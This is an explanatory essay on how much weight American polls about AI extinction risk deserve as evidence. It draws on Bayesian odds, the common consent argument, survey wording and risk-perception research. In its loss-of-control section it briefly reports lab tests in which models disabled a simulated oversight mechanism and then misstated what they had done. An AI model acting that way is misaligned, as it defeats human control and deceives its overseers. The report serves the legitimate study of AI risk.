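# How much public worry about AI risk counts as evidence

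## When a worry counts as evidence

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could threaten human survival. People who look at this poll disagree about whether it is evidence about AI or only about what Americans think.

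One answer is that mass worry is a warning. Thomas Kelly's *Consensus Gentium* (2011) opens with a remark John Stuart Mill made about belief in God. Mill said that an opinion many people share starts with some presumption in its favour, and that whoever rejects it has to point to some other cause of its popularity. Tens of millions of people with different jobs, politics and temperaments share a worry about AI. Most of them gain nothing by worrying, and they would bear the loss if they proved right. By the same reasoning as Mill's, until somebody offers a better explanation, the likeliest reason so many people worry is that AI poses a real risk.

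The other answer is that the worry is noise, to be managed with better information. Few respondents have studied how AI models are trained or tested, and what they know about extinction risk comes from other people's stories. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and called AI leaders irresponsible for scaring the public. On this view, the worry needs managing because it can do harm. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe the extinction talk will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval.

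After a listener berated the commentator Andrew Sharp for not speaking up for ordinary people terrified by AI risk, Sharp wrote in *Some of All Fears* (2026) that anxiety about AI is rational but that the public argument of the preceding ten days had been absurd and irresponsible. This distinction is useful because a belief can be true even when people give bad reasons for it.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

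Other people's belief is evidence for a claim when learning of the belief ought to make someone more confident that the claim is true. How much more depends on a comparison. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The *prior probability* is the confidence a person had in the claim beforehand. The sums are easiest in *odds*, which set the chance that something is so against the chance that it is not, so that a probability of 1 percent becomes odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then comes down to a single multiplication:

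new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose fire breaks out in a restaurant kitchen on one evening in a hundred. A good smoke alarm sounds on 95 percent of the evenings with a fire and, because of burnt toast, on 5 percent of the evenings without one. Its likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19, so a cook who hears it should raise the odds of a fire from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16 percent. A faulty alarm that sounds on 95 percent of all evenings catches just as many fires, but its likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 95, or 1, so hearing it leaves the odds at 1:99.

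A poll can mislead in the same way, because a large figure such as 73 percent is not strong evidence by itself. Its weight depends on how much more probable that level of concern would be if AI does endanger human survival than if it does not. If films, headlines and dislike of technology companies would have produced the same answer either way, the ratio of the two probabilities is one and the poll leaves the odds unchanged. If people's worry responds to real danger even a little, the ratio is somewhat above one and the poll raises the odds somewhat.

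The arithmetic also applies to people who like the poll's result. When the good alarm stays silent, the cook's odds of a fire fall from 1:99 to 1:1,881, because silence is much more common on safe evenings. Likewise, anyone who counts public worry as a sign of danger must be ready to count public calm as a sign of safety. A campaigner who would have attributed public calm to ignorance is not using the poll as evidence.

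If Huang really assigned zero probability to catastrophe, no poll, accident or laboratory result could change his estimate, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Presumably he meant a very small probability, which evidence can change.

### Danger, acceptability and the right to be heard

People who cite polls on AI often confuse three questions that have different answers: whether the danger is real, whether the public finds it acceptable, and whether the public has a right to be heard about it.

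For a dam above a town, the chance that it will burst, the risk residents will accept and their right to be heard are separate questions. The chance that it will burst in the next fifty years depends on concrete, rock and rainfall. Residents may refuse a chance of one in ten thousand, or accept one in a hundred for the sake of cheap power, and neither choice is a mistake about engineering. They also have a claim to be heard simply because they live below the dam, even if their guesses about the concrete are hopeless. Only the first question concerns evidential weight, meaning how far learning what people believe should change one's own probability that they are right.

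The Quinnipiac survey touches on more than one of these. The 86 percent of respondents who support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if that slows development, are stating a trade they would accept. One of the university's professors remarked alongside the results that the industry needs to give people a reason to welcome AI, which is also about acceptance, since a perfectly safe technology can be unwelcome. Even the survival question is a little mixed, because a respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely may still be "very concerned" about it, given what is at stake.

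Whether the public should have a say over AI is a separate question from whether its estimate of the danger is sound. Some people confuse the two and treat the estimate as sound because they think the public must have a say. Others make the opposite mistake and conclude that they may ignore the public because they think its estimate is poor.

### Loss of control, and why nobody has a track record

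Much of the fear about survival rests on *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct powerful AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company that lost the ability to shut down one model but easily regained it a few hours later would fit the European wording but not the safety report's definition.

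Some researchers would draw the boundary much wider. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss the subject at length rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they treat it as a matter of degree. On their account, people can lose some control to AI far short of superintelligence, and the potential for this has existed for a long time. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "loss of control" poorly defined and very broad. Read strictly, it includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails.

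Whether loss of control has "already happened" depends on how large an event counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes small failures in laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal at all costs disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. The report distinguishes these from severe scenarios, which it calls hypothesised. Those would require systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and people who deploy them where they can do real damage. Nobody has observed all three together at scale.

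Public worry about AI is hard to weigh because it has no track record. A cook can learn how good a smoke alarm is by keeping a record of fires and false alarms. No such record exists for loss of control, and none could ever confirm a warning of human extinction, since no one would survive to keep it. AI specialists have no track record on this question either, and they are widely split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A reader therefore cannot judge public opinion by checking it against an agreed expert answer.

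Waiting for better data is also risky. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless or harmful policy and waiting may leave society exposed. That is a reason to look hard at weak and indirect evidence, including what people believe, without overstating its strength.

Lay judgement could deserve some weight on how AI is deployed and very little on what it will be capable of. Few people outside the field can judge what the next model will be able to do, but more of them have watched an employer or a public agency install a system in a hurry because a competitor had one. The report lists that kind of commercial pressure among the things that shape where AI ends up. A single poll number doesn't separate worry about deployment from worry about capabilities.

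### The argument from common consent

Philosophers have long argued over whether widespread belief in a claim is itself a reason to believe it, usually with God as the example. The *argument from common consent* holds that because so many people have believed in a deity, there probably is one. Kelly traces an explicit version to Plato's *Laws* and lists Cicero, Calvin and Grotius among its later supporters. Its standing has since collapsed, and *The Common Consent Argument* notes that readers are now more likely to meet it as an example of the bandwagon fallacy. Kelly defends only the modest claim that widespread belief is one significant piece of evidence among others. Someone can accept this and remain an atheist, because other evidence may outweigh it.

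It is hard to deny that other people's beliefs can be evidence, since everyone relies on them daily. Kelly imagines a man who thinks the recycling collection is tomorrow and then sees that all his neighbours have put their bins out. He should change his mind. One reason is that his neighbours may have information he lacks, perhaps from a notice he threw away, and their behaviour gives him indirect access to it. Mill thought this was the only reason, so he regarded opinion as second-hand evidence and held that a thinker should examine the grounds directly. Kelly replies that other people's opinions still count when everyone has the same grounds, because people make mistakes in reasoning. If nine people work through a sum and agree on the answer, and a tenth gets a different one, the tenth has probably made a mistake, even if he is the best calculator of the ten.

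Less informed opinions count as evidence too. Kelly describes two people who estimate the share of black marbles in an urn, one after watching ten draws and the other after watching a different six. Suppose the first saw seven black marbles and the second saw two. The first has better evidence, but she should still lower her estimate from 70 percent to about 56 percent, because together they have seen nine black marbles in sixteen draws. Similarly, the fact that experts know more about AI is not enough to dismiss the public's view, though the public would need to have some evidence that the experts lack.

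Linda Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more basic starting point. Nobody can prove that their own senses, memory and reasoning are reliable without using those same faculties, so everyone has to begin by trusting them. By using them, we learn that other people have faculties of the same kind. It would be odd for someone who wants the truth to trust their own faculties over other people's merely because they are their own. So another person's belief gives us some reason to share it, and a stronger reason if many people hold it independently, unless something we trust more counts against it.

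Zagzebski extends the argument to emotions, which matters here because worry is partly a feeling. She grants that fear is often exaggerated, but points out that it can still be an exaggeration of the right response. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, a later reply to critics, Zagzebski (2017) adds that communities tend not to notice their own prejudices and usually learn of them from outsiders. AI researchers are a community in this sense, and so are the people who fear them. But her argument only supports trusting people who are similarly placed and are using their faculties as well as they can, and a person answering a pollster in a few seconds may not meet either condition.

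The standard objection is that a belief can spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. Kelly's test is whether the truth of the belief is part of the best explanation of its popularity. If ten people separately work out a sum and all get 138, the best explanation is that the answer is 138. If one person did the sum and nine copied, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that one person's answer. Zagzebski concedes that a million people who took a belief from a single source may add nothing to the evidence from that source. Even a reasonable belief can be worthless as evidence. In another of Kelly's cases, a man frames his butler so skilfully that everyone reasonably concludes the butler is guilty. The man learns nothing from their agreement, because he planted the clues.

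Loren Meierding applied Bayes' theorem to the religious argument and judged it a valid inductive one, which helps connect all this to the smoke alarm. If a common cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio moves towards one. Ball's charge against the AI industry is an objection of this type. Kelly observes that a rival explanation need only be plausible to weaken support for the claim that people believe something because it is true. If the rival explanation fails under scrutiny, that support returns. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the concern long before there was an AI industry to promote it, which is evidence that the industry didn't invent the idea, though most Americans may still have heard of it through the industry.

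People also rarely copy beliefs entirely uncritically. Kelly notes that people who pick up a belief from a common source can later drop it after experience or reflection, so the fact that they still hold it may provide some additional evidence. How much it provides depends on how critically they think about the belief.

To weigh the 73 percent, we therefore start with what respondents say they fear, then consider where the fear came from and how many separate judgements lie behind it. Next we review other hazards, including cases in which lay people corrected experts and cases in which public alarm was wrong. We then compare the public with experts and forecasters on AI itself, and look at what happens to opinions after people learn more. Only after these steps can we estimate the likelihood ratio and decide how policy and public communication should take it into account.

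## Establish what people say they fear

Four American polls about AI risk came out in just over three weeks in September and October 2026. The pollsters asked four different questions, and a respondent could have agreed with the majority in all four polls while putting the chance of human extinction at one or two percent.

### Four polls from one autumn

Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called it "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, but that accounts only for chance in who was sampled. A loaded question can shift the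 result by much more.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That harm could be anything from a car crash to a massacre, so respondents who report this worry are claiming much less than those who gave the Politico answers.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, which was about human survival, 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73 percent. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. When respondents had to choose between two dangers, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about harm by autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction).

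Those two results limit how much of the 73 percent we can attribute to fear of losing control. Even if everyone who chose the agents was also concerned about survival, they would account for only 33 of the 73 points. At least 40 points must come from people who are concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater worry. Many of them may fear the agents too, but the poll does not show that 73 percent of Americans are afraid of rogue AI.

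In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation. These are views about policy, and people can want the government to keep AI under human control without expecting that control to be lost.

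The way a pollster reaches people may also affect their answers. For a July survey of registered voters, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers. If it did the same in September, its respondents spoke to a stranger while Politico's answered on a screen. The research group Rethink Priorities, which surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, pointed out that embarrassment could push answers about extinction either way, since some people fear sounding unhinged and others fear sounding naive. So it also asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 percent, while 9 percent of respondents held that view themselves. The small gap might mean that a few people were hiding their fears, or only that people are bad at guessing what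 others think.

### Concern is not a probability

People who tell a pollster they are very concerned about extinction from AI may still think it unlikely. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18 percent of Americans were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities noted that respondents could have been reporting how likely they thought this was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these. When Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, 72 percent answered only a little or not at all. Both polls are too old to describe opinion today, but they show that two reasonable measures of worry can give very different results.

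Quinnipiac's wording is even vaguer. Its release describes people as concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Both someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred and someone who expects to see it happen could agree with that.

General unease about AI probably accounts for part of the answer. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the 1,397 respondents to a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Only seven points separate that figure from concern about human survival, which is a far more extreme worry. Some respondents probably used the survival question to register a dislike of AI that they would have expressed in answer to almost any question about it, though it is possible that nearly everyone who dislikes AI does fear for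 the species. The 2023 survey also supports the first explanation, because daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting it to do more harm than good than with expecting it to cause extinction.

Politico's answer options are closer to probabilities, but only "almost certain" states one. "Significant" and "moderate" can describe the size of a chance or the size of the loss. If the 17 percent who chose "almost certain" meant it literally, about one American adult in six is nearly sure that AI will destroy humanity. Some people surely believe this, but others may have picked the strongest answer to show how strongly they felt. The milder answers also call for caution. In the same poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of destruction but only 48 percent wanted to pause development, so at least 15 percent of the sample saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Their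 answers are easier to understand if "moderate" meant something like "can't be ruled out".

### How the wording and the answer options push people

Adding or removing a middle option is one of the simplest ways to change a poll result. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34 percent expected more good than harm, and 13 percent gave no opinion. A few months earlier, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years and let them answer that good and bad would be equal. Thirty-five percent chose that option, while 39 percent expected a negative impact and 18 percent a positive one. The two questions differ in other ways, and opinion may have changed over the summer. But without a middle option, people with mixed views have to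 pick a side or decline to answer, which can produce a majority that would not exist if the options were different.

How a survey describes AI matters too. Early in 2023, Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Two months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48 percent. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have led people to imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities could not be sure this caused the difference, because its own question also gave people more levels of good and harm to choose from.

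It is easy to overlook whether a poll question sets a time limit. YouGov's 2023 poll set none, and 44 percent of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22 percent thought this at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within ten. Politico's September question also seems to have had no time limit, so its 63 percent may include people thinking as far ahead as the year 2300.

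People also tend to go along with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. By naming a danger, a pollster implies that somebody takes it seriously. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study in which 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI in October 2025. Before each rating, participants read a short explanation of the worry, often with a vivid example. The explanation for autonomous weapons described swarms of drones going into cities to take out targets. The average rating was above "somewhat concerned" for every worry except the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer. When people worry about almost everything on a list, their worry about any one item reveals little about it. The ranking is more informative. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top, while handing over more and more control to AI systems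 came seventh, in a large group of worries with similar scores.

Question wording can change the size of a lead in a poll, but pollsters can't produce any answer they like. In 2023 YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause on some AI research. One version of its question mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. Support was lower, at 51 percent, but still twice the opposition.

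### What people choose from a list, and what they raise themselves

A person who rates dangers one at a time can be very concerned about all of them, but a poll that asks for the single greatest danger leaves out most of that concern. In the April 2023 survey, only 4 percent of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent picked nuclear war. Asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI. But in the YouGov poll from about the same time, which asked people to rate each cause separately, 44 percent called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely.

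Both figures can mislead. If a survey allows only one choice, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent from nuclear war and 9 percent from AI will choose nuclear war, and the survey won't record that they are also very worried about AI. Separate ratings can overstate worry, because respondents can say they are worried about one more thing without having to choose it over anything else.

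British pollsters have used a format in between. A Rethink Priorities (2024) report on British attitudes to existential risk cites repeated YouGov polls in which people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. People who rank AI just behind nuclear war can name both, but those who are uneasy about everything must still leave out most of the list. The results can't be compared directly with the American 4 percent, because AI is more likely to be named when people have three choices instead of one.

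An open question also removes the list, so people have to think of the danger themselves. Without a list, people would seldom have mentioned a danger that one American in twenty-five picked from a short one in 2023. That may have changed in the autumn of 2026, with its news about rogue agents, and open questions would help show whether it has. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) reports a national poll, taken in March and April before that news, in which people described what scared and excited them about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, is a small example from the Associated Press report on the October poll. His number one concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said that people relate to it. A pollster who asked him only about human survival would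 probably have recorded that he was concerned and missed what worries him most.

The September Quinnipiac survey shows how rarely people give an answer they aren't offered. When respondents had to choose between harm by human users and harm by autonomous agents, only 2 percent volunteered that neither would harm humanity. On the survival question, 11 percent chose "not concerned at all," which was one of the options. The questions differ, but the gap probably exists partly because only the second answer was offered.

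### Opinions people form on the spot

Some respondents have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse called their answers "non-attitudes". He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, which included a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides from one interview to the next, but answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the answers four years apart would have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest were answering more or less at random.

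Poll results can look steady from year to year even when people have no real opinion and answer at random, because random answers average out to about the same total each time. To detect this, a pollster has to ask the same people again. Annenberg did so in 2026, interviewing 1,241 adults in February or March and again in June or July. The correlation between people's first and second answers would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 if the first answer didn't help predict the second. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the United States and 0.55 for building data centres nearby.

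A correlation of 0.64 is far from random, but the first answer accounts for only about 41 percent of the variation in the second. In the same survey, Annenberg also asked a factual question, how often people had used AI in the past month, and that correlation was only 0.66. Some of the differences arise because habits change in four months and people misremember. Even so, Americans' general view of AI is about as steady as their reports of their own behaviour, so few of them can be making it up afresh each time. The calculation slightly overstates how steady their views are because it leaves out 152 people, presumably those who gave no opinion in one interview or the other.

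Annenberg did not ask about extinction or loss of control, and opinions on those may well be less firm. In its spring survey, 30 percent were unsure how AI would affect American competition with China, and 26 percent were unsure how it would affect household utility costs. Human survival is surely a harder subject than utility bills, yet only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer when asked how concerned they were about it. People can report a feeling without having thought about the facts behind it, so the low rate of "don't know" is not evidence that nearly all Americans have considered the matter.

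### Two percent, or one in thirty million

One remedy for this vagueness is to ask people for a number. The Forecasting Research Institute did this alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For comparison, the institute also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants.

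At first these members of the public answered in percentages. Their median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI. Both numbers look sensible and fall between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he at first wondered whether the researchers had learned anything from the tournament that they could not have learned from random people on the internet.

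The institute then asked the same people the question in a different form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn baby becoming president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X". The median became 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

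The estimate for AI fell from 2 percent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million corresponds to about 270. A government would make AI a top priority if it took the first estimate at face value, but would treat it as a minor hazard if it took the second.

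Neither figure should be called the public's real estimate. Asking for percentages pushes answers up, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and expressing a tiny chance means typing zeros after a decimal point.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers, recommends expected frequencies such as "5 in 10,000" for chances below 1 percent for much the same reason. But with the "1 in X" form, readers sometimes think a bigger denominator means a bigger risk, so they judge 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who made that mistake while filling in X would have typed a very large number to express great fear.

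The examples also influenced people's answers. Researchers call a list of comparison risks a risk ladder, and *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* argues for using one because it lets people judge an unfamiliar chance in context. But the ladder also gives them a set of answers to choose from. When Karger's team repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger could not tell whether they were badly miscalibrated or just meant that the risk was very low. The institute had changed the examples and the answer format together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing one group tiny probabilities written as percentages and another group only fairly large ones written as odds.

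Public officials, like ordinary respondents, can struggle with small probabilities. Karger recalled an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of human extinction at perhaps 15 percent. She seems to have meant this as reassurance, though a specialist in catastrophic risk would find the number alarming.

Other surveys add to the spread.

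| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| American respondents in earlier Rethink Priorities research | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 15% |
| College graduates, answering in percentages | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| The same graduates, given examples and "1 in X" | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Between 40% and 60% |

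The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and judged a broader outcome than extinction. The 15 percent from Rethink Priorities is a median, but the most common answer was about 1 percent, so the median describes neither the many people who thought the risk tiny nor those who thought it large.

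Anyone who quotes a "public probability of doom" should include the question and the answer format, and should not use the number in a cost-benefit calculation. Such numbers can still support comparisons. If pollsters ask the same question in the same format every year and the median doubles, something has changed, even though neither median is a sound estimate of the danger.

### Four checks before quoting a poll

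- What did the pollster ask? Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something AI could potentially do, so "73 percent expect AI to threaten human survival" would misreport it.
- What was the alternative? The survival question did not set AI against nuclear war, climate change or anything else. When Quinnipiac did set autonomous agents against human misuse, misuse won by 19 points.
- How stable is the answer? Look for the same people answering twice, or for different wordings that give similar results. Support for a pause in 2023 passed the second test, and numerical estimates of extinction fail both.
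- Which claim does it bear on? AP-NORC's 8 in 10 is good evidence that Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. It is much weaker evidence that they expect control to fail, and weaker again that it will.

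## Trace where the worry comes from

Public worry about AI is not evidence of danger if people would be just as worried even if AI were safe. We can apply this test to each cause of the worry. Most people's worry has several causes, and surveys can't cleanly separate them, but worry from some causes is much better evidence than worry from others.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, Americans fought over nuclear power stations but accepted cars, which killed around 50,000 of them a year. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied what people meant when they called one thing riskier than another, using a method researchers call the *psychometric paradigm*.

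Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the original 1978 study with Americans recruited online. Participants judging risk ranked 30 activities and technologies from least to most likely to kill. They gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so something twice as risky got 20. They then rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales. Four scales described the harm: whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, whether death is immediate or delayed, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut dread. The other five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can avert it, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, and how well the people exposed understand it.

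The researchers averaged the ratings and looked for qualities that went together. For example, people tended to see voluntary risks as controllable and well understood. *Factor analysis*, a statistical technique that finds a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the nine scales to two dimensions. One was *dread*, which covers hazards that are catastrophic, fatal, frightening and, in later studies, uncontrollable. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In the repeat study, dread had more influence than before, but the order of the 30 risks had hardly changed since 1978, and only handguns ranked above nuclear power.

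The best-known result comes from *Rating the Risks*, in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how several groups ranked the risks of 30 items. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of a business and community club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while the lay groups' followed it only moderately. Lay people were also thinking about disasters. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, whereas an official safety study had put the prompt deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300.

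In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic argued that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Lay people care whether those exposed had a choice and whether one accident could kill thousands. These are real features of a hazard that an annual death toll leaves out.

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, argued that the model explains much less than its supporters believed. They had averaged many people's ratings, which cancels out individual quirks and makes any pattern look neater. Among individuals, the model explains about 20 percent of the variation in perceived risk, not 60 percent or more. Dread may also result from perceived risk, since people who decide that something is dangerous will probably come to dread it. The experts in the famous comparison were a very small group of professional risk assessors who rated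 everything from surgery to mountain climbing, and Sjöberg did not believe they could be experts on all of it. In *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000), he reported that people's sense of interference with nature predicted their fear of nuclear waste much better than the standard dimensions did.

Sjöberg also found that once people think an accident is possible, its severity affects their judgement of the risk much more than its probability does. So people could say they are very concerned about extinction from AI even if they think it is very unlikely. They would be just as worried if AI were safe, as long as they could not rule the danger out. Slovic's defence of lay people therefore applies to how acceptable a hazard is, not to how likely the disaster is.

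### Where AI falls on the two dimensions

An AI takeover would score near the top on most of the nine scales. It would be new, involuntary, catastrophic, fatal and, by definition, uncontrollable. A chatbot that drafts emails would score low on nearly all the scales, so a respondent's rating of "AI" depends on which one they have in mind.

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the psychometric approach to survey 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat, on likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The scales did not include dread or unfamiliarity, so the results do not show where AI falls on either. They do offer some evidence about control, because people's ratings of the risk to themselves and the risk to society were very strongly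 correlated. When Sjöberg surveyed Swedes about computers and the internet in 1999, they saw the risks as mainly a problem for others. He has found that such a gap usually appears when people think they can protect themselves. The correlation in the AI study does not prove that people considered the two risks equally high, but it suggests that they see AI as harder to avoid than a computer virus.

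AI probably evokes less gut dread than its worst case would suggest. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. People who felt about AI the way the League of Women Voters felt about nuclear power would surely have ranked it higher.

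Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the worry either. The Swedes in the 1999 survey had a very positive attitude towards computers, even though the internet was new and 40 percent of them avoided both it and email. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg concluded from several decades of research that novelty contributes little to perceived risk. People evidently don't fear every new technology, so their fear of AI can't be dismissed as evidence on that ground.

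### Judging a danger by how much one likes the thing

People often judge how risky a technology is by how much they like it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, named this shortcut the *affect heuristic*, "affect" meaning a feeling that something is good or bad. They argued that risk and benefit tend to rise together in the real world, because societies ban things that are both dangerous and useless. People nonetheless judge things to be safer the more useful they seem.

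To find out whether feeling was responsible, they asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some students took as long as they liked, while others had 5.2 seconds for each item. Time pressure should have weakened the link between risk and benefit ratings if the students were carefully weighing one against the other, and strengthened it if they were relying on a general feeling. The link was stronger under time pressure, with an average correlation of −0.37, compared with −0.12 without it. For chemical plants, the correlation went from −0.10 to −0.62. In a second experiment, information designed to make people feel better or worse about something like nuclear power changed their judgements of both its risks and its benefits. The student sample was small, but Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in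 *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, tested the affect heuristic again and, with one exception, confirmed it.

People answering a telephone poll are in much the same position as the students with the clock, which may be why some of them seem to use the survival question to express a general dislike of AI. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens their job would answer the same way even if AI were safe.

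Brauner and colleagues' results suggest that people may worry about AI partly because they see too little benefit in it. When people judged AI scenarios overall, perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk. People who see little use in AI will therefore tend to feel negatively about it, and may then also judge it more dangerous. If so, companies could reduce public worry by making AI more useful, even if the chance of losing control of it stayed the same or rose.

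### Stories about machines that turn on their makers

Stories about artificial servants that rebel are much older than computers. In some versions of a Jewish legend, a rabbi in Prague brings a clay figure, the golem, to life and it runs amok. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill every human but one. These plots long predate any evidence about AI, so Americans would find a machine uprising just as easy to imagine if AI were safe.

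It is harder to say whether such stories make people worry. A review by Brauner and colleagues cites a British study in which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal identified four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI. Most of the eight involved anxiety, and the benefits outweighed the risks in only two. The study shows how the British talk about AI, but not that films cause their anxiety. News coverage could also cause worry, but Fast and Horvitz, also cited in the review, found that thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI were more often positive than negative. Another study in the review found that headlines became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT. For hazards in general, *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) found that easily remembered examples explain only a minor part of perceived risk and that research had not clearly identified media content as a cause.

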